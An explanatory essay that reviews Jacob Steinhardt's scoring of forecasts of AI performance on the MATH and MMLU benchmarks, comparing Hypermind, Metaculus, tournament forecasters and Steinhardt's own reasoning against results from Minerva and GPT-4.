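# Steinhardt's "AI Forecasting: Two Years In": scoring predictions of machine-learning progress

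## What did the forecasters have to predict, and what happened in the first year?

*AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), a post by Berkeley machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt on his blog Bounded Regret, scores predictions of how well AI systems would do on two benchmarks by 30 June 2023. Each benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which a system gets a percentage score. Steinhardt ranked his own forecasts and the combined forecasts of users of Metaculus, a public prediction platform, about equal at the top. AI experts came next, followed by generalist forecasters with strong track records. The forecasters his research group had paid for, on a platform called Hypermind, came last.

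The post is Steinhardt's second report on a contest that began in 2021. The forecasters did badly in the first year. They were paid to make predictions, and they thought an AI system had almost no chance of solving half of a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but Google announced one that did.

### The contest

Steinhardt described the contest in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, published on 18 August 2021. His group had commissioned six questions for professional forecasters. Two were about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use, and are not discussed further. For each of the other four, forecasters had to predict the state of the art on a particular benchmark, meaning the highest eligible score reported for any system, on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

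MATH, which Steinhardt's group had released earlier in 2021, consists of competition maths problems with free-form answers, so a system has no options to choose from. The best score at the time was 6.9%. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a video clip. The fourth benchmark measures robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled images. An adversary alters each image slightly to cause a mistake, and the score is how often the system still gets the label right.

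Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, split across the four target dates and weighted towards the later ones. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and forecasters could enter until the end of September 2021.

The eligibility rules for MATH were loose. A system could write out its working before answering, and its developers could train it however they liked, including on MATH's own training problems, as long as they kept it away from the test problems. They did not have to release the system. Its score only had to appear in a paper or through an official channel of an industry lab, such as a company's research blog, and Steinhardt would settle unclear cases himself. The MMLU rules were stricter about training. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a later question that reuses the Hypermind wording, excludes any system trained specifically on MMLU data and uses a public leaderboard to settle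 doubtful cases.

It was unclear whether systems with access to a calculator or code counted for the MATH forecast. In a comment under the 2023 post, someone who had helped collect the human scores on MATH insisted that they did not, because a script can try a thousand options on a problem meant to test reasoning. That restriction came from an early 2022 clarification on a separate Metaculus question. Another reader couldn't find it in the text of the question Steinhardt was using.

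### How to read a forecast

Forecasters submitted probability distributions, not single numbers. For example, a forecaster predicting next year's best MATH score might put 30% of her probability below 10, 50% between 10 and 20, 15% between 20 and 30, and 5% above 30. If she spread the probability evenly within each band, her median would be 14, the score with half her probability on either side.

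Suppose the result is 22. She put 83% of her probability below that, so the result fell at her 83rd percentile. Her median is the 50th percentile. Her 90% credible interval, the range she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result, runs from about 2 to 30, with 5% of her probability on either side. A result of 50 would be far outside it.

One such miss doesn't show that she forecasts badly, because her 90% intervals should miss the true value about one time in ten. A forecaster is calibrated if, over many forecasts, her stated probabilities match how often things happen. She can be calibrated and still not very useful if her intervals are extremely wide.

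Paying people for this takes some care, because a badly designed prize rewards bluster. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting what she really believes. Ask the same forecaster whether the score will top 20. She believes there is a 20% chance. Charge her the squared gap between the probability she reports, p, and what happens, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Her expected penalty is then

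0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p²

which comes to 0.16 if she honestly reports 20%, 0.20 if she rounds down to zero, and 0.25 if she says 50%. No other answer beats the honest one. Forecasting platforms typically pay professionals by some rule of this kind.

### June 2022

The point forecasts below are the ones the Hypermind crowd had settled on in 2021.

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Within the crowd's 90% interval? |
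|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Two misses out of four are weaker evidence of general overconfidence than they seem. If the questions were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of them about one time in twenty. But both misses were on tests of language models, so a single mistake about language models could have caused both.

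On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, already above the forecast for June 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla widened the gap in March 2022, scoring 67.5%.

The best score on MATH jumped from 6.9% to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, when Google published its Minerva model. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. If Google had published a day later, the official result would have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast would have been slightly too high. Even then, Minerva's score would have far exceeded the crowd's forecast for June 2023, which was only 21%.

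Minerva combined several known ideas. Google started from PaLM, its largest language model, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics, keeping the formulas that earlier data collection had often thrown away. It prompted the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), then sampled many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer (majority voting). Voting added almost 17 points. Without it, Minerva would have scored about 33%, and the crowd had forecast 31% for the middle of 2024, so the forecast would still have been about two years behind.

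The forecasters expected faster progress on MATH than Steinhardt did. In 2021 they predicted accuracy of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. "I'm still surprised that forecasters predicted 52% on MATH," wrote Steinhardt, who had commissioned the forecasts, adding that he assumed they were right and he was wrong. He wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. Both he and the forecasters were too low. A separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

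Robustness, in the bottom row of the table, was the only benchmark to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt took this as a worrying sign that capabilities were moving quickly while safety properties lagged. It is weak evidence, because the shortfall was under four points on one image benchmark, and the result was inside the forecast interval.

### Was progress surprising, or were the forecasters bad?

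In late 2022, Steinhardt gave a talk titled *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) at a machine-learning workshop. A skeptic could answer no, on the grounds that the contest's forecasters weren't trying or didn't know the field, that they had to use a clumsy tool, and that their errors were then mistaken for evidence about AI.

Steinhardt estimated that the average payout was about $80 per person for a whole benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast. The incentive was weaker for 2022. Only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 in prizes was for that year, and if the six questions shared it equally, each participant could expect seven or eight dollars per question, which is too little to get many people to read machine-learning papers. Because forecasters were competing for a fixed prize pool, they also had a reason to keep their thinking to themselves. Eli Lifland, a contestant who posted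 his reasoning anyway, found very little discussion on the question pages.

Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, and the limit varied between questions for no evident reason. In his notes on MMLU, Lifland wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is standard deviation, a measure of spread). Another participant, commenting under *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, recalled that the cap "massively constrained some predictions". The commenter also thought that Hypermind's traders knew less than forecasters elsewhere, and that seeing the current score had probably led the less informed traders to forecast lower.

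If Hypermind's cap on the width of forecasts caused the misses, the crowd's real beliefs may have been wider and more accurate than the recorded ones. Lifland's forecasts give some idea of how much the cap mattered. When Steinhardt reviewed the first year, he cited Lifland's forecast as a check on the crowd's and showed a chart of it. Lifland replied that the chart was for a different question, but that his MATH forecast hardly looked better and had been "quite poor". He had not used all the width Hypermind allowed him on MATH. With a freer interface he would have put more weight on high scores, but he still thought it 90% likely that the actual result, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that a looser cap would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. The interface may therefore account for a fair part of the MMLU miss and almost none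 of the MATH miss.

Lifland is an imperfect control because he had expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about the pace of AI, and he finished 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 round. A better check is the forecast Steinhardt bought separately from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its track record and its interest in AI. He paid about $2,500, at a high hourly rate, and the group used software that let it draw any distribution it liked, so none of the complaints about Hypermind apply. Samotsvety's forecast of how well AI systems would do on MATH in 2026 put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile, so the group saw roughly a one in four chance of a higher score. Google had reached 50.3% by the middle of 2022.

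The Hypermind crowd, which was underpaid and had a bad interface, gave a median forecast of 52% for 2025. The well-paid specialists thought a score like that was unlikely even by 2026. If low pay and ignorance of AI explained the crowd's low forecasts, the specialists should have forecast higher scores than the crowd did. But this is only one forecast by one group, and Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so the two checks may not be independent.

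Steinhardt also responded to the charge of ignorance by arguing that machine-learning researchers would have done worse. His evidence was his own surprise in 2021 and the fact that at least one person had told his group that the MATH dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He admitted that no researchers had registered predictions in advance. Informal remarks are a poor basis for comparison. He later became more optimistic about expert forecasts after the 2023 results, in which experts who wrote down numbers beat the generalists.

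A more telling criticism than those about pay or software is that hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH when the forecasters made their predictions, so the low scores were weak evidence of how hard the test was. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, made this point after the results came in. He recalled Lambada, a language benchmark on which the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year, and suggested that even 80% on MATH should have had more than a 5% chance, while granting that this was easy to say afterwards. Lifland came to agree that he had given too little weight to how fast scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise. Another forecaster, who had relied on published descriptions of MATH as very difficult, downloaded the problems after Minerva and found that a large chunk of them only required plugging numbers into a formula. The problems and the history of other benchmarks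 had been public all along, and a careful forecaster could have used them to put much more probability on high scores, whatever the pay.

Steinhardt seems to have eventually conceded half of the objection. In December 2025, a commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, cited his contest as an example of huge underestimates and guessed that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, had not paid for it. Someone who is almost certainly Steinhardt, since they call the forecasts "my forecasts", replied that it had. This is consistent with an entry on Open Philanthropy's site, *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021), which records a $147,180 contract with Hypermind in March 2021 for forecasts on AI development but doesn't name the contest.

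Steinhardt added that the money had mattered mainly because it led him to choose Hypermind over its competitor, Good Judgment. In retrospect, he said, Hypermind's forecasters "seemed not super good at AI questions" or weren't trying hard enough. But he had also worked with very good forecasters who focused on AI, and their preregistered predictions showed that progress had surprised them too.

In July 2022, Steinhardt asked machine-learning researchers who wanted to defend their reputation to record numerical predictions for the coming year. On 17 July, after an hour-long exercise with his research group, he registered his own predictions for MATH and MMLU.

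## Who forecast best in 2023, and how firm is the ranking?

OpenAI's GPT-4 settled both questions. It came out in March 2023 and scored 86.4% on MMLU. At the end of May, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported 69.6% on MATH, using a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematical text. The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote among them decided the answer.

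These were the forecasters' medians in July 2022, almost a year before the deadline:

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | About the same as Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| **Result, 30 June 2023** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

Steinhardt had registered several points on each distribution, so anyone can check the percentiles he later reported. On MATH he put 33% of his probability below a score of 66 and 50% below 73. The result was 3.6 points into that seven-point band, which held 17% of his probability. If he spread it evenly, the share below the result was

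33 + (3.6 / 7) × 17 ≈ 42%

Steinhardt, who worked from a smooth curve, gave the figure as 41. On MMLU he put 50% below 82 and 75% below 89, so the same method gives

50 + (4.4 / 7) × 25 ≈ 66%

which matches his own figure. He was a little too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU, and both results were well within the range he expected.

The Metaculus crowd was slightly more bullish than Steinhardt. He judged that it had done slightly better, because bullishness helped on MMLU, where his own miss was larger. But the margin may be zero. Steinhardt missed by 3.4 points on MATH and 4.4 on MMLU. The crowd's MATH median was one point above his, so it missed by 4.4 points there. If its MMLU median was also one point above his, it missed by 3.4 points on MMLU, and the two forecasts had the same total error.

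On MATH, Hypermind's median was 5.5 points too low, but the result fell within its range, and Steinhardt thought Hypermind had beaten both him and Metaculus because its distribution was narrower. On MMLU, the result was far outside Hypermind's distribution. The cap on the width of forecasts, a complaint from the first year, can't explain this, because the median itself was 14 points too low. Steinhardt had warned in July that this median, 72.5%, looked wrong. A model combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would have scored about 74%. Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August to respond. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% that autumn.

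### The tournament forecasters

The other two groups in Steinhardt's ranking, AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong track record), did not forecast the 2023 scores. They took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 study of threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute ran the tournament in four stages over four months, partly to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the incentives rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

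The XPT asked about MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030. In August 2023 Steinhardt had no 2024 results, so he used forecasts from Metaculus users as a stand-in. Their median forecasts for mid-2024 were then 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU, and they had a year more of information than the XPT's forecasters. He took each group's 95th percentile, the score that the group gave AI systems only a 5% chance of beating, and looked up the probability that Metaculus users gave to AI systems beating that score. If a group agreed with Metaculus users, that probability would be about 5%.

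| Forecaster | Chance of passing the 95th percentile on MATH, per Metaculus | Same for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | No figure |

On MMLU, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance to an outcome that Metaculus forecasters put at about 50%. The experts did better on both benchmarks, even though their median and 95th percentile were closer together, which makes an overshoot more likely. Their MATH median for 2024 was 80%, and Steinhardt's was 80.7%. His 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, a difference he attributed to having practised calibration.

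This test is flawed because its percentages show how far each group was from Metaculus, which was itself a contestant. Steinhardt trusted Metaculus partly because it had done well on the two 2023 questions. All the XPT medians were below the Metaculus median, so if Metaculus was too bullish, the test penalised the XPT groups for being right. The test also measures only the upper tail, so a forecaster could pass it on MATH by putting the 95th percentile at 99.9%. Steinhardt's advantage over the experts rests on a difference of 2.5 points at the top of the scale.

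Steinhardt also counted the superforecasters' early MATH forecasts against them. In the XPT's first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, though Minerva had reached 50.3% on 30 June. He took this as a sign of bad intuitions, but allowed that they might have run out of time and that the experts might have done better only because they had heard about Minerva. By the final stage, around October, at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's blog as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

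Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about level at the top, followed by the XPT's experts, its superforecasters, and then Hypermind. The experts' strong showing surprised him, because a year earlier he had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He suggested that experts who register a forecast are more likely to be right than those who don't. He also guessed that effort mattered, since his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the XPT's experts had to write down numbers and had a small financial incentive to get them right.

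Both explanations are plausible, but he was comparing different people at different times. Minerva may also explain much of the change, since anyone who forecast after June 2022 had just seen the MATH record jump by 43 points.

### Two questions and one model

Steinhardt acknowledged that he had only two questions. Prieto (2023) used 69 resolved questions to analyse Metaculus's AI forecasts in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Steinhardt also described himself and Metaculus as well calibrated, but two results can't establish that, because both would also have landed near the middle of intervals that were much too wide. He didn't calculate a score for anyone, so there is no agreed way to weigh Hypermind's narrow, fairly good MATH forecast against its very poor MMLU one.

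The two results are not independent, because GPT-4 produced both. If OpenAI had held the model back until July 2023, both scores would have been lower, and Hypermind's forecasts would have looked much better.

The top two forecasts weren't independent either. Steinhardt's first median for MATH was 71%, but he raised it to 73% after seeing that Metaculus had 74%. His original number was two points closer to the result. On MMLU he found that he already agreed with Metaculus and kept his forecast. A tie between them is therefore weaker evidence for either forecaster than two independent successes would be.

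The groups also forecast at different times. Steinhardt registered his forecasts on 17 July 2022 and used the Metaculus forecast from the same day. Hypermind stopped taking forecasts four weeks later, after he had published his reasoning, and the XPT's final forecasts mostly date from October. If anything, these differences make the ranking more convincing, because the lowest-ranked groups had more information.

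One reader asked whether Hypermind's figures included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated. These forecasts can't have had much influence on MATH, where the crowd's prediction for 2023 had risen from 21% to 64.1%. They might have lowered the median on MMLU.

Hypermind's MMLU forecast also lacked input from at least one well-informed participant. Someone who took part in both Hypermind and the XPT commented on Steinhardt's post that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another reader objected that prediction markets are supposed to encourage insider trading. A third replied that an insider's duty is to the company that shared the secret. If other insiders also abstain, crowd forecasts on this kind of question will tend to miss the most important information.

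### Which MATH scores counted

The 69.6% was a baseline in Lightman and colleagues' paper. Their main result was 78.2%. They trained a second model to check solutions line by line, then submitted the one it rated highest among the 1,860 instead of taking a vote.

To train the checker, the researchers had people label 800,000 solution steps as correct, incorrect or unclear. The solutions covered 12,000 problems, including 4,500 of the 5,000 in MATH's test set. They then tested everything on the other 500. Steinhardt's rules allowed any training that didn't use the test set, so he excluded the 78.2% score. A simpler checker, which learned only whether whole solutions were right or wrong, scored 72.4%. He didn't use that score either, presumably for the same reason.

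The score was genuine, although achieving it broke a clear rule. The checker was not trained on any of the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues used for the test, but it had an advantage over earlier systems because it was trained on more problems of the same kind.

In Steinhardt's distribution, 78.2% falls between his median of 73 and his 80th percentile of 84:

50 + (5.2 / 11) × 30 ≈ 64%

So Steinhardt's own forecast would have held up under either ruling. The ranking of the forecasters is more fragile, and the date Lightman and colleagues published mattered as well as the ruling. In August 2023, Zhou, Wang and colleagues gave the previous record on MATH as 53.9% in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, apparently overlooking the 69.6% result. If Lightman and colleagues had published in July instead of May, the official result would probably have been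 53.9%, which is below Steinhardt's 10th percentile.

| MATH result | Hypermind median (64.1%) | Steinhardt median (73%) | Metaculus median (74%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.9%, if the paper had come out in July | 10.2 too high | 19.1 too high | 20.1 too high |
| 69.6%, the official result | 5.5 too low | 3.4 too high | 4.4 too high |
| 78.2%, under a looser rule | 14.1 too low | 5.2 too low | 4.2 too low |

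Each forecaster has the closest median in one of the three rows. Distance from the median isn't a full score, since it ignores how wide the forecasts were, but the MATH results still seem unlikely to support a confident ranking of the three. Hypermind ranks last only because of its MMLU forecast, which looks bad regardless of the MATH results.

The 69.6% is slightly uncertain because it comes from 500 problems. If those were a random sample of the test set, the standard error is √(0.696 × 0.304 / 500), or about two percentage points. A score two points lower would be at about the 37th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and a score two points higher at about the 47th.

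Steinhardt was both a contestant and the judge of unclear MATH results, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy" when he registered his forecast. Excluding the 78.2% score put his MATH median closer to the result than Metaculus's, and including it would have reversed that order. It's hard to hold this against him, because the ban on test data dates from 2021, before he had a forecast of his own, and he still ranked Metaculus slightly ahead overall.

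Some Metaculus users may have expected the higher score to count. In the last crowd forecast shown for Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median was 76.3%, and even the lower quartile, 70.7%, was above the official result. The crowd was further from that result than it had been in July 2022. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, where GPT-4's score was clearly eligible, the last median was 86.6%, almost exactly right.

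### Calculators

The best reported MATH score jumped again in August 2023, the same month Steinhardt published his ranking. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that can write Python code, run it and react to the output. It scored 69.7% with no special instructions, and 73.5% when they told it to check each answer with more code and fix any mistakes. The score rose to 84.3% when they had it try each problem 16 times and took a vote that gave more weight to answers that passed the check. That is around the 80th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast.

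The paper came out too late for the June 2023 deadline, but it prompted the argument about calculators in the comments on Steinhardt's post. One commenter wanted to bar calculators on MATH, noting that the humans who took the test had worked without them, as the rules of the AMC and AIME, two American maths competitions, require. The same commenter accepted calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams behind it permit them.

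Another reader thought the distinction made little sense for a computer, because the calculator runs on the same hardware as the model and a language model could in principle contain its own calculator. The reply was that a human brain is a computing machine too, and exams that ban calculators still allow mental arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues' results by subject, which compare GPT-4 reasoning in words alone with GPT-4 using code, support the worry about what such a score measures. Code added 28 points in number theory, where a short script can often try every candidate answer, and 27 in intermediate algebra, but only 17 in geometry. Much of the improvement probably came from computation that would have been laborious by hand, so a forecaster who wants to know how well models reason would learn more from scores without code.

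The case for counting results obtained with a calculator is stronger under the contest's rules, which didn't mention tools. In July 2022, Steinhardt also listed calculators among the ways the MATH score might rise over the following year. He gave about even odds that someone would try one, provided that at least one industry lab published a paper focused on maths. He probably wouldn't have included calculators in his forecast if he had meant to disqualify such results.

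## Was Steinhardt's own forecast right for the right reasons?

Steinhardt's forecast was only partly right for the right reasons. His median for MATH was within four points of the result, but he later estimated that the two improvements he had expected to help most added nothing to that result. A doubtful step in the arithmetic helped his MMLU forecast. Anyone can check this because he published his reasoning along with his numbers in July 2022.

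In their hour-long exercise, he and his research group listed things that might matter, looked up facts, made first forecasts, discussed them and revised.

### Two routes to 71% on MATH

The group started with the ways someone might improve on Minerva, whose score of 50.3% was less than three weeks old. Steinhardt guessed how many percentage points each could add:

- Beating majority vote: 8 points, and possibly as many as 25. Minerva often produced the right answer without producing it most often, so a better way of choosing among its answers would raise the score.
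- More maths training: about 5 points. Google had trained its largest Minerva model on 26 billion tokens (fragments of words) from a collection of 38.5 billion, so some of the material was still unused.
- A better-trained starting model: 4 points. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla had shown that models like PaLM were too big for the amount of text they learned from, so the same computing budget could buy a better model.
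- Better chain-of-thought prompting: 3 to 5 points. A second prompt might, for example, ask the model to fix mistakes in its first attempt.
- A larger model: a couple of points.

Some of these guesses were better supported than others. The 25-point ceiling came from the Minerva paper. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) estimated that their mid-sized model found a properly reasoned solution to at least 68% of the problems in at least one of 256 attempts. Majority vote picked the right answer for only 43.4%.

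The 4 points for better training took two steps. Making Minerva 8.7 times bigger had added about 7 points, and Chinchilla's training method seemed to be worth a fourfold increase in size. If every doubling adds the same amount, that gives

7 × log 4 / log 8.7 ≈ 4.5

which Steinhardt put at about 4. The 7 points are probably too low a starting figure, because Lewkowycz and colleagues gave the largest model much less maths training than the mid-sized one, 26 billion tokens against 109 billion. The figures of 8 and 5 were intuition.

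The list adds up to between 22 and 24 points. Steinhardt's median forecast, assuming a large organisation tried, was a total gain of 21 points, which would take the score to 71%.

He also extrapolated the trend. The record had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% since March 2021, or about 2.9 points a month by his calculation. Another year at that pace would give

50.3 + 12 × 2.9 = 85.1%

But scores on new benchmarks tend to jump and then slow down, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace:

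50.3 + 0.6 × 34.8 ≈ 71%

The agreement between the two routes on 71% is less reassuring than it looks. The trend is a line through two points, and the whole rise happened on the day Google published Minerva. Steinhardt also chose 60% of the earlier pace partly because he thought many easy improvements remained, so his list had already influenced the trend estimate. At 50% of that pace the estimate would have been 68%, and at 70% it would have been 75%.

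Finally, there might be no progress at all. Steinhardt counted six leading language models since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the chance of a year without one is

e^(−1.7) ≈ 18%

He guessed there would be 1.1 large projects aimed at maths a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, there would be about a 6% chance of neither appearing. He doubled this to 12% because a slow year for one would probably be slow for the other, and because a new model might come out without a competitive MATH score.

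He combined all this by judgement. His first distribution had a median of 71% and a 12th percentile of 55%, which reflects the chance of almost no progress. He then moved it slightly towards the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

### A doubtful step in the MMLU forecast

Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and maths subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. It scored 75.0% on them and Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A model as good as the better of the two on every subject would therefore gain

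(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. Steinhardt thought there was a 65% chance that someone would build one.

He then made two estimates, both starting from 74.2%. In the first, other easy improvements might add 5 points, giving 79.2%. The second used the record's recent rise of about 1.2 points a month. Three-quarters of that pace would add 10.8 points in a year, giving 85%. He leaned towards a median of 83%, but lowered it to 82% to allow for the 18% chance that no leading model would appear.

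The 85% is too high. The 10.8 points are a year's growth in the published record, but Steinhardt added them to a score that no model had achieved. Adding them to the actual record gives 78.3%. Earlier records had also come from combining known ideas, so the trend already includes that kind of progress, and the extra 6.7 points count it twice.

He could reply that the record was already three months old, so the trend had 15 months to run. At 0.9 points a month that gives 81%, which recovers 2.7 of the 6.7 points. Either way, a corrected forecast would have had a median of about 78% or 79% and missed GPT-4's 86.4% by seven or eight points instead of four. If the rest of his distribution had moved down with the median, GPT-4's score would have been just above his 75th percentile. The corrected forecast would still have been respectable, and much better than Hypermind's, but some of the accuracy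 of his actual forecast was luck.

The 6.7 points also depended heavily on majority voting, which GPT-4 did not use to set its record. Without voting, Minerva scored 63.9% on the science and maths subjects, and the combined model would have gained only 3 points.

### Where the MATH gain came from

In his August 2023 post, Steinhardt estimated how many percentage points each factor had contributed to the new record of 69.6%. The table compares these estimates with his guesses from a year earlier.

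| Source of improvement | Guess in July 2022 | Estimate in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Beating majority vote | 8 | 0 |
| More maths training | 5 | −1 |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5 | 8 |
| Better-trained model | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | Not listed | 2 |
| **Total** | **22 to 24** | **18** |

Steinhardt had expected 13 points from the first two rows and got −1, but the other rows made up most of the difference. He called his reasoning "good but not great". That seems fair for the list as a whole, since it included most of the right items, but it was a poor ranking of what would matter most.

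Steinhardt was also slightly wrong about what he had predicted. He recalled saying that a 14-point gain was easy to imagine, and concluded that he had expected only some of the improvements to happen. But 14 points was his 25th percentile, and his median of 21 is close to the total gain from all the improvements he had listed.

The 2023 column is itself guesswork. The record rose by 19.3 points, so the breakdown leaves 1.3 unexplained. The breakdown also depends on facts about GPT-4 that only OpenAI had. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, its computing budget and how the company built the training data. Steinhardt carried over the 4 points for better training from his own forecast, so the match in that row doesn't confirm the forecast. He raised the figure for a larger model from about 2 points to 5 without knowing how large GPT-4 was.

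The biggest item is the 8 points for chain of thought. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to MATH's training problems, kept the ones that reached the correct answer, and trained the model on those. Steinhardt called this chain-of-thought distillation. He took the 8 points from Huang and colleagues, who in 2022 had used a similar technique to raise a model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 74% to 82%.

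Later work supports the general idea. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) tested it on MATH with Google's PaLM 2 models. Training on the models' own correct solutions helped more than training on human-written ones, and also improved majority-vote scores.

But 8 points seems too much in this case. Singh and colleagues gained more by repeating the process than from a single round, and Lightman's team did only one round. Lightman and colleagues also said that they intended the training only to teach the model to put each step of a solution on its own line. And Lewkowycz and colleagues found that training Minerva on MATH's own problems didn't improve its results, although it helped PaLM. They concluded that this kind of training helps a model less if it has already learned from a lot of good maths text. GPT-4 probably had, since OpenAI mixed training problems from MATH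 and GSM8K into its general training data, a fact that Steinhardt's breakdown leaves out.

A result from the spring of 2023 also suggests that GPT-4 itself accounts for more of the gain. In *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the public version of GPT-4, which had not had Lightman's extra training. They fed its earlier answers back to it as hints until it gave the same answer twice in a row. It scored 53.9% on MATH without a majority vote, about 20 points above Minerva's 33.6%, also without a vote. On other maths tests, the hints raised scores by up to about five points. Subtracting that leaves perhaps 15 points for the model, compared with the 11 that Steinhardt attributed to better training, larger size and more data combined. The comparison is rough because the prompts also differed.

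The number of votes may account for the missing 1.3 points. Google had the largest Minerva model answer each MATH problem 64 times, while Lightman's team used 1,860 solutions per problem. According to Lewkowycz and colleagues, 64 votes give 97% of the accuracy that a very large number would. The other 3% would have added about one and a half points to Minerva's score.

### MMLU and scale

GPT-4's MMLU result is simpler to explain. OpenAI showed the model five example questions with their answers before asking it each test question. The model answered without writing out its reasoning or looking anything up, and nobody had trained it specifically for MMLU. Steinhardt concluded that most of the gain came from scaling up, as he had predicted, though he had slightly underestimated how much scaling would help.

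He reached this conclusion by elimination. GPT-4's size and training data are secret, so an outsider can't separate the effect of a bigger model from that of better text. But his broader prediction, that the record would come from general progress in language models rather than from work aimed at MMLU, was clearly right. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 70.0%, more than 16 points lower.

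### Four lessons for the next forecast

Steinhardt ended his review with four things to remember next time. He didn't say how they would change his numbers, but the MATH forecast gives some idea.

A new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. Lightman's team trained GPT-4 on about 3 billion tokens of maths text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. They also filtered it more strictly, so even the −1 is uncertain. Every item on Steinhardt's July 2022 list could only add points. If he had let "more maths training" range from, say, −2 to 7, his median would have been lower and his distribution wider.

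Training data grows along with models, but Steinhardt had calculated the benefit of a larger model as if it would learn from the same amount of text. He estimated that this lowered his MATH forecast by only 2 points, but the same mistake would make any forecast about a new generation of models too low.

Companies also use tricks that they don't report. He suspected that some might make chain-of-thought distillation a standard part of training without mentioning it. A forecaster can't list such tricks by name, but can add a few points for "other" and put more probability on very high scores. It also helps not to rely too much on counting model releases, since capabilities can also improve between releases. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives examples, including answer-checkers like the one Lightman's team built.

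The last lesson, by contrast, is a reason to lower a forecast, because people may not get around to using a well-known trick. *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022) reported average gains of 5 to 6 points on maths tests from prompts whose worked examples had more steps. That was about what Steinhardt had expected from better prompting, but GPT-4 set the MMLU record without any chain of thought. He also thought majority vote would be fairly easy to improve on, but it was still the baseline to beat in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026). Forecasters can account for this by multiplying each possible gain by the chance that someone will achieve it and publish it in time. An 8-point improvement with a 50% chance of appearing adds 4 points to the average forecast.

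Two of these corrections lower the forecast and two raise it, so together they might hardly move the median and would mainly widen the distribution. None of them would have fixed the double counting on MMLU. Steinhardt doesn't mention that error in his review, where he rated the reasoning behind the MMLU forecast "fairly good".

### Why publish the reasoning?

Two results are too few to judge forecasters by, since even 64 can be too few. Prieto cites an earlier analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found only weak and inconclusive evidence that the forecasts were biased.

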